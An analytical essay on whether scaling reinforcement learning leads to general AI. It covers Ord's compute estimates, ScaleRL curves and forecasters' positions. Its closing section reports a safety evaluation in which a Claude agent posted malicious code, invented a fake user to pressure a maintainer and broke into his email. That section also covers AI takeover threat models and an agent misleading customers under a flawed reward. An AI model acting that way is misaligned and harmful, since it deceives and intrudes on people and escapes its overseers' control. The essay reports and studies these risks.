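But not all of these bits are about quality. The earlier grader passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so when half the answers are right, each of its marks carries only 0.40 bits about correctness. A judge that prefers long answers supplies plenty of information, but some of it is about length.

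The limit matters most for slow, rare outcomes. If one new business in 100 succeeds, collecting 10 bits of information from pass/fail results takes at least 124 businesses, and more computing power can't make those results arrive sooner.

### Ord's estimate of what RL computing buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimated the return on RL computing from charts OpenAI published about its own models. Two charts from the launch of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, plot its AIME score, one against RL computing and the other against thinking time. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes that cover a 100-fold increase, so Ord could compare the slopes.

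A 100-fold increase in thinking time raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL computing raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the slope was roughly half as steep. At half the slope, an equal gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

equivalent increase in thinking time = √(increase in RL computing)

Ten times more RL computing therefore has about the same effect as 3 times more thinking time, and matching the effect of 100 times more thinking time takes 10,000 times more RL computing.

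Ord checked the rule against later models. A chart for o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in the computing power used for RL. At equal scores, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL, though OpenAI had not said how much RL GPT-5 had.

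Poor returns had mattered little until then because RL started from such a small base. The table shows what a tenfold increase does to the total cost of training if pretraining stays the same:

| RL computing as a share of pretraining | Total training cost multiplied by |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 |

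A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much computing power for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase in RL computing to bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning. After that, gains would no longer be cheap, and most progress from RL would require models to think for longer, which raises the cost of every answer.

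He also estimated how much more computing RL alone would need to match a full step between GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining than the last. Earlier studies had equated such a step with about 1,000 times more thinking time. Squaring that figure gives a million times more RL computing, which he considered infeasible.

#### Objections to the estimate

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. If the o1 chart's slope of 33 points per 100-fold increase holds throughout, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times more RL computing, while the o3 chart gives about 7,400. This difference hardly changes the argument, but the estimate for a full GPT generation is more sensitive to its assumptions. If a generation were worth 300 times more thinking time instead of 1,000, that estimate would fall from a million to 90,000.

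A more serious objection is that the two kinds of scaling are not independent. Ord himself points out that RL allowed models to make good use of reasoning that was about 30 times longer, so crediting the gain from longer reasoning to thinking time alone understates RL's contribution. Developers can also train later models on the best results of long reasoning, so that they reach similar answers with fewer tokens.

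RL can also shorten reasoning directly. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised long thinking. On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its solutions again and improved further. Higher scores therefore don't always require a permanent increase in the computing power used for each answer.

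The slopes also come from tests of one company's methods, mostly on one mathematics competition. A better method could have a different slope or limit.

### Ceilings and speed in ScaleRL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared RL methods in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tracked the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

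R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the computing spent so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A method can therefore be fast but have a low ceiling, or slow with a high one. For two imaginary methods that start at 30%, with B = 1:

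| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, half the gain by 2,000 hours | Ceiling 70%, half the gain by 8,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45% | 38% |
| 8,000 | 54% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 58% | 62% |
| 128,000 | 60% | 68% |

A developer who stopped at 8,000 hours would choose the wrong method for a long run. After 32,000 hours, quadrupling the computing adds less than 2 points to the first method's score.

In the real experiments, several choices changed the ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by removing small mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling than an 8-billion-parameter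 model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the RL computing power.

Other choices, including how the training program averages over answers and how it keeps the processors busy, mainly affected speed. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, a disputed step in GRPO, made little difference to speed or to the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. When they reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings at different speeds.

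The curves predicted longer runs well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For comparison, DeepSeek's first RL run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a different type of chip.

These results support premise 5 when RL runs longer on the same model and problems. They don't show a ceiling for RL in general, since a bigger model or a better method raises the ceiling. In these experiments, more computing meant more passes over about 52,000 problems, so the curves don't show what happens when developers keep adding new environments.

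The rewards came from mathematics and, in one run, code. Khatri and colleagues leave more structured rewards, and language models that reason while grading, to future work. An S-shaped curve may not fit such rewards, because a model trained too long against an imperfect grader can get worse instead of levelling off, as in the rubric experiments described earlier. In that case, the amount of useful computing depends on the grader as much as on the method.

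### How pretraining changes the return on RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study pretraining and RL because varying both together would be far too expensive with leading language models. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then to imitate written-out lines of play, and then used RL to train them on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 for a puzzle if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

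They found that two properties of pretraining predicted the results of RL. Models with a lower pretraining loss, meaning that they were better at predicting human moves, scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more data also improved faster as RL continued. The joint law is

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining data) × log₁₀(RL computing ÷ reference amount)

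where f gives the score at the reference amount of RL and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose a briefly pretrained model scores 30% at the reference amount and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while a longer-pretrained one scores 40% and gains 6. With 100 times more RL, they score 38% and 52%. To reach even 40%, the first model would need about 320 times the reference amount.

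According to the fitted law, RL's best share of a fixed budget rose as the budget grew, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If that pattern held for leading models, developers would do best to expand pretraining and RL together. Letting RL grow to many times the size of pretraining, which Ord argues would be very expensive, would then be a poor use of money anyway.

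The law describes the score from one attempt per puzzle. With 16 attempts, RL barely helped the larger models, and extra pretraining often helped more. In chess, RL taught models to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and they still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. Both experiments had exact rewards and plenty of relevant pretraining data. A chess database records nearly every decision in each game, while written records of management do not. Larger pretraining runs may therefore improve a model's commercial judgement less than they improved its chess.

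### Predictions outside the training field

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a scaling curve fitted to one field also works in others. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps, the S-shaped one and a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. They then continued training to step 350, which took the total computing to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

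In the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other began to level off. A short run therefore can't reliably show whether a ceiling is near. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less so for individual tests of coding and planning.

More training in one field can also make a model worse in another. After the same mathematics training, the performance of the Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which training favours the strategies that work on the training problems. If none of those strategies suits another task, training reduces the use of strategies that do, and extra computing power reduces it further.

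### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Ord's forecast

The most common measure of overall progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). It uses more than three dozen of them and requires at least four scores for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

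Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined this index and three other measures. It found that progress had sped up on the index, a mathematics index, and the length of task that models can complete half the time. Scores for reasoning models jumped at first and then rose two to three times as fast as those for other models. Epoch can't attribute this to RL alone, because developers increased RL and thinking time over the same few months.

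The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts, without tools, to submit working machine-learning code. Epoch suggests that RL training has not focused on this kind of task, but notes that it has only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If that explanation is right, the faster progress depended on which environments developers built, not only on computing power.

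Scores kept rising after Ord's forecast. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, which Epoch later gave as 169. Epoch reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in the November 11, 2026, issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen about 2 points in the two months between these models, but it rose 5. Over the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, it rose 24 points, or about 19 a year.

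Ord had worried that developers might be losing the ability to turn more computing into more intelligence. There was little sign of that over the following year on tasks like those in the index. His narrower forecast is harder to judge, because he allowed for a jump or two after GPT-5 and the leading companies don't publish how much computing they use for RL. The gains could also have come from something other than RL. Meta, for instance, reports that its new pretraining methods match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Ord's arithmetic about a further million-fold increase in RL still holds, but progress evidently didn't depend on such an increase.

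The index can't show whether more computing power makes up for weak reward, because it mostly measures tasks with good reward signals. Epoch warns that the measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks themselves. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November, but Hong found that neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

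A single scale can also hide a gap between skills. Suppose someone averages 40 tests, 36 of which are easy to grade. If scores rise by 10 points on those 36 and stay the same on the other four, the average rises by 9. Epoch's method is more sophisticated than an average, but it can't recover information about work that few of its tests include.

### Which weaknesses computing can repair

More computing power can make up for random grading errors. Suppose a grader is so noisy that training needs 100 times as many attempts as it would with a perfect grader. If scores otherwise followed Ord's slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a model trained with the noisy grader would score 30 points lower for the same amount of computing. This would delay progress for a long time but not block it permanently, and improving the grader would usually cost less than buying the extra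 computing power.

A model can learn to exploit systematic errors in its reward, and more attempts don't fix those errors unless developers use some of the computing power to find and correct them. Thinking time helps when a model can recognise which of its ideas is better, as in the story-writing experiments. A larger budget would probably not have helped the research agents in the shadow evaluations, because they didn't use the budget they had.

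Premise 5 is therefore strongest for longer RL against a fixed, flawed grader, and for outcomes that happen too rarely to provide many results to train on. It is weakest for pretraining, which can improve a model at open-ended work without rewarding that work, and can also make later RL more effective. For example, a company that doubled its pretraining budget could get a model somewhat better at management without a grader for management, if the extra text or the larger model captured more of what good managers know.

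## The main positions on whether scaling is enough

Most people who argue about scaling agree that general intelligence includes open-ended work (premise 1) and that RL needs a reward with some connection to quality (the weaker form of premise 2). They disagree about the other three premises. They don't use this numbering themselves, so the table gives the answers their arguments imply.

| Position | Premise 3: nobody can supply good reward for open-ended work | Premise 4: skills transfer too little | Premise 5: more computing can't compensate | Does the present recipe lead to AGI? |
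|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present recipe is enough | Partly accept | Reject | Reject | Yes |
| Models must also learn on the job | Accept for work specific to one employer | Accept | Accept | Only with an addition |
| Models need a different foundation | Reject, because experience supplies reward | Accept | Accept | No |
| Weak judgement may slow progress | Partly accept | Undecided | Undecided | Perhaps, with delays |
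| Flawed reward threatens control | Accept for control, reject for capability | Reject | Leave open | Quite possibly, and soon |

### The present recipe is enough

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argued for the current approach in Sequoia Capital's 2025 *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He thinks more intelligence requires three ideas: the transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), pretraining at scale, and reasoning. He predicted that people looking back from 2035 would add no new fundamental ideas to this list, though refining the three would take a lot of hard work.

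McGrew's view implies that premise 4 is false. He calls intelligence a "thin" problem, meaning that an improvement in one area helps in every other, so work on mathematics also makes a model better at legal reasoning. He calls a model's personality a "thick" problem, because people have to think at length about how the model should behave.

His main evidence is that an earlier plan worked. He recalls that when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3 in 2020, the next steps were fairly obvious to the people there. They expected that more pretraining and the ability to handle images would improve the models and eventually lead to one that could use a computer, and they were starting to experiment with letting models think for longer. All of this happened. But predicting one set of steps correctly is limited evidence that no further idea is needed.

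McGrew's own distinction can also be used against his claim about law, because deciding when a client should settle a lawsuit looks more like a thick problem than a thin one. The decision depends on the client's finances, temper and appetite for risk. In the transfer experiments described earlier, mathematics training barely improved open-ended answers from a model that could already converse. McGrew gave no figures for his claim, but the models he worked on at OpenAI were much larger than those in the experiments.

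The leading companies train on many kinds of work, not just mathematics, and expect this breadth to carry over to the rest. Zhan, in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, puts their budgets for training environments in the billions of dollars. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) describes a $10 billion industry that produces such data, where one environment might cover a task as narrow as a cross-border leveraged buyout and be designed by someone who has worked on such deals.

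Mathematics has a different purpose in this strategy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* that it served as a "North Star" for improving the technology. Mathematics problems can be as hard as researchers like and still have a definite answer, so researchers can see clearly whether a new method works before they try it on work that is harder to grade.

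Zhan, a venture capital investor, doubts that buying environments will have lasting value. He argues that people who design environments supply opinions rather than measurements, which makes the environments easy to game. He sees more promise in companies whose reward comes from the physical world, such as laboratories that test new materials.

### Models must also learn on the job

Patel treats the spending on environments as evidence against the companies' own forecasts. By June 2025, he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast, which led him to expect slower progress (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in teaching them Excel in advance, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

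Patel illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and has many other small tasks like this. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

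At that point Patel accepted all three disputed premises. He cited Ord's low estimate of the gains from extra RL computing. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years. He expected AGI, which he defined as fully automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, to arrive within a decade or two.

The dilemma is weakened by the fact that a company expecting a human-like learner in three years can still profit from teaching its models Excel now. Advance training can also be cheaper. If a million copies of a model each used $1 of computing to learn a common program on the job, the total cost would be $1 million, whereas training once in a $20,000 environment could give every copy the skill. Patel concedes this for common tools such as browsers, so his argument is mainly about skills specific to one employer. A reader comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website adds that OpenAI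 may buy specialist data to sell specialised models to high-paying customers, which would be little evidence of how well RL generalises.

According to *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki, by contrast, considers in-context learning more data-efficient than RL and expects it to keep improving. In this kind of learning, a model learns from material in its prompt without any change to its parameters. A model that could make good use of a year of a company's records in this way might learn the job with current training methods.

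Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main weakness is generalisation. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he discussed why models do so well on tests but have had a limited effect on the economy. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that he called their generalisation "inadequate" and suggested RL training or poor choice of data as possible causes. According to the summary of one of his explanations in Learning Library's *AI Models*, researchers design RL training with benchmarks in mind, so they themselves are the "reward hackers". The resulting model scores well, but may fix one bug only to bring back another.

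Sutskever's explanation supports premise 4 and implies that adding more training tasks of the same kind won't help much. But it is a year old, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the weakness he was explaining has since shrunk, at least where feedback is immediate.

### Letting AI find the missing method

In his December 2025 essay, Patel also considered a reply from people who expected AGI soon. They said RL on checkable tasks only had to produce an excellent AI researcher, and a million copies of it could then work out how to learn from experience. Patel compared this to the old joke about a firm that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had occupied people for most of a century.

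He has since adopted much the same view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

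Progress in mathematics did most to change his mind, including OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also cites figures from inside the companies:

- METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its research.
- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
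- At OpenAI, the heaviest 10% of AI users among the researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer.

These figures warrant some caution. As invertedpassion notes, Anthropic kept METR from publishing many of the data points, and it benefits from the appearance of acceleration because it will soon sell shares to the public. Spending on agents measures how much people use them, not how much they achieve.

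Patel's argument depends on AI research being easier to score than most open-ended work. Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work and don't need new theory for its own sake. He thinks many advances come from persistence and combining known ideas. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

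If Patel is right, the argument from reward could be sound and still be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because models trained with the present recipe might themselves find the change it needs, even if they remained poor managers and advocates until then. Patel still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

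In the same discussion, Patel answers an objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote on X that turning a vague goal into a metric that nobody can game is most of the work of making AGI. He points to existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks, as when researchers developed the transformer for translation, then found it also worked for predicting text and generating images.

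Patel's reply is convincing for pretraining, where prediction error is close to what researchers want to reduce, but less convincing for learning on the job, the ability he considers missing. A video game gives a score within minutes, so a method could do well on games and still learn little from a year inside a company. In Epoch's test, described earlier, models also failed to match a recent human training method even though they had an automatic score to aim for.

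### A different foundation

Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, and his former student Khurram Javed think the current approach has the wrong starting point. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also dislikes the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks learning is always continual and a separate training phase is odd.

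Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation, and the agent has to keep correcting it for its current situation. Suppose 2% of what a model knows about a market goes out of date each month. After a year, 78% would still be correct (0.98¹²), and after three years only 48%. A larger training run would give the model a better start, but its knowledge would go out of date at the same rate. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because it can't contain what its source left out.

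Sutton and Javed therefore accept the conclusion about the present recipe but not premise 3. They think reward is available from the world and the problem is that the model stops learning. Their view is close to that of *Reward is enough*, though they more explicitly reject pretrained models as the foundation.

The most serious practical difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases older skills. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps a network able to learn by regularly resetting a few of its least useful units. People who train current models, however, describe a harder problem. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a September 2026 discussion, reports that Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, sees forgetting set in after a few hundred small updates. This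 happens both when the model imitates examples and when it is trained by on-policy distillation, the family of methods that includes self-distillation. RL changes the model less, so it preserves old skills better but adds little new knowledge.

An agent that learns continuously still has to wait for slow results, so an Oak Lab agent running a business would have to learn much more from each result than current models do. The founders want to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Nothing like it exists yet, and the pretrained models they reject have the better record so far.

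Both sides have money at stake. Oak Lab and Safe Superintelligence benefit if investors believe the leading companies' methods fall short, while those companies benefit if investors believe the methods will keep working. Patel's podcast has carried advertising for AI products, including Grok Bot.

### Weak judgement and the gap between training and work

In the September 2026 discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. Their answers describe what could go wrong, which is not necessarily what they expect.

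Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, suggested that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but still do poorly in real work, a difference AI researchers call the sim-to-real gap. He considered a permanent gap unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation. He had sounded less optimistic the year before. Patel's December 2025 essay quotes him comparing the use of paid experts to write training examples with the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge as rules. The scale of that effort had led him to expect AGI slightly later.

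John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to judgement as a limit on how useful models are. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive if its judgement is poor or it can't check its own work. He also described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, some of them call it AGI, and after about a month of use it starts to seem stupid. He thought this cycle might repeat more times than people expect.

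O'Neill asked how far the current approach to AI is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He compared AI with computer chips, whose steady improvement depended on a series of separate inventions. According to 张, O'Neill thought AI might reach a point where it needed an invention that existing models could not make.

O'Neill's history of GPT challenges the argument Patel made two months later. He distinguishes research with a clear target from open-ended science, in which nobody can state the target in advance. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next token across large amounts of text. More work on improving game scores would not have led to that approach. Patel can reply that researchers now have better measures to aim for, but the next major change might again require a measure that nobody is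 using.

Schulman expects that deciding what people want will be the last part of the work humans keep. He says companies need large teams for the later stages of training because people have to judge how a model should behave in a great many situations. This supports a version of premise 3 in which graders are possible but continue to depend on human judgement. Schulman also thinks RL has a drawback in creative work, where models trained with it reuse the same themes and character names.

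Despite these concerns, all three found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. Schulman thought that in three to four years, AI might surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer. All three work for companies that build or run AI models, so they have reason to expect progress, though perhaps less reason to exaggerate what the largest companies' unreleased models can do.

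Lambert is more sceptical. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large training jobs. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

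Recent experience counts against slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and multiplying their timescales by one to three would have given good forecasts. Todd's own forecasts were too slow. However, forecasts can be scored only on measured outcomes, so this record is weaker evidence about progress in AI's judgement.

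### Limits on capability and limits on control

The five premises concern a limit on capability, in which poor reward prevents a model from acquiring a skill. In a limit on control, the model acquires the skill, but training does not make it use the skill as people want. Suppose a company rewards a sales agent for every signed contract. If the agent never learns to sell, the reward has limited its capability, but if it becomes excellent at selling by misleading customers, the limit is on control.

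Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, is mainly concerned about control. He described the underlying problem earlier in *What failure looks like*, under the heading "You get what you measure". He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by "takeover" he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world, and ordinary people could no more stop them than they could stop the US military.

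Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to complete its task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent invented another user to argue that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email. Deceiving a stranger takes some understanding of people, which no answer key scores directly. The incident therefore suggests that a model can develop social skill while its developers fail to control how it uses that skill, though one case can't show how common such behaviour is.

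Christiano's position requires premises 3 and 4 to be false as claims about capability, because a takeover would be much less likely if poor reward kept models weak at strategy and persuasion. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. He thinks it would be good at learning from real experience once it had the chance. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on current training methods staying the same.

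Christiano told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and about a 10% risk of a takeover in that time. He put the risk significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate, which is near 50% if the companies fail to take proactive steps. A constant 10% annual risk would come to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). The higher estimate is consistent with a risk that grows over time, but it also assumes less caution.

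He thinks better graders would help with control for the next few generations of models. After that, he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves. A grader good enough to teach a skill may therefore not be good enough to ensure that a model uses it safely. For example, a model can learn a lot about business from a reward that doesn't penalize occasional fraud, but a company can't safely put that model in charge of its accounts.

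Christiano has changed his mind about the speed of progress. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month helped change Christiano's view. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. His main recommendation, that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, goes against OpenAI's commercial interest.

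Lambert doubts that fast progress will lead to extinction. In *Where I stand on RSI*, he argues that the competitive culture around the leading companies amplifies every fear about AI, and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. Mowshowitz shares much of Christiano's concern, but he warns in *Quickly, There’s No Time* against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Missed dates are a good reason to distrust a precise forecast, but the argument about control would apply equally to a system that arrived in 2040. That argument would be much weaker if developers could show that models trained on flawed rewards reliably behave well when nobody is grading them.
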